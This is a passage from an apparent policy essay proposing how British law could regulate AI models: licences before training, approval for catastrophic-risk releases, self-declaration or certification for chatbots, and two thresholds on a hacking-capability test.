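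For the British release, Parliament could therefore require the developer to get a licence before training a model of this size, and approval limited to catastrophic risks before releasing it. The chatbot would go through self-declaration, or certification if the developer designed it for children or companionship. Each business customer would be responsible for its own product.

Hacking could fall into either category. A model that helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's bank account harms a consumer, but someone could use the same skill to shut down a hospital or an electricity grid. The act could set two limits on a single test of hacking ability. A model above the lower limit would need filters and monitoring, and the developer could declare for itself that these were in place. A model above the higher limit would need the regulator's approval.
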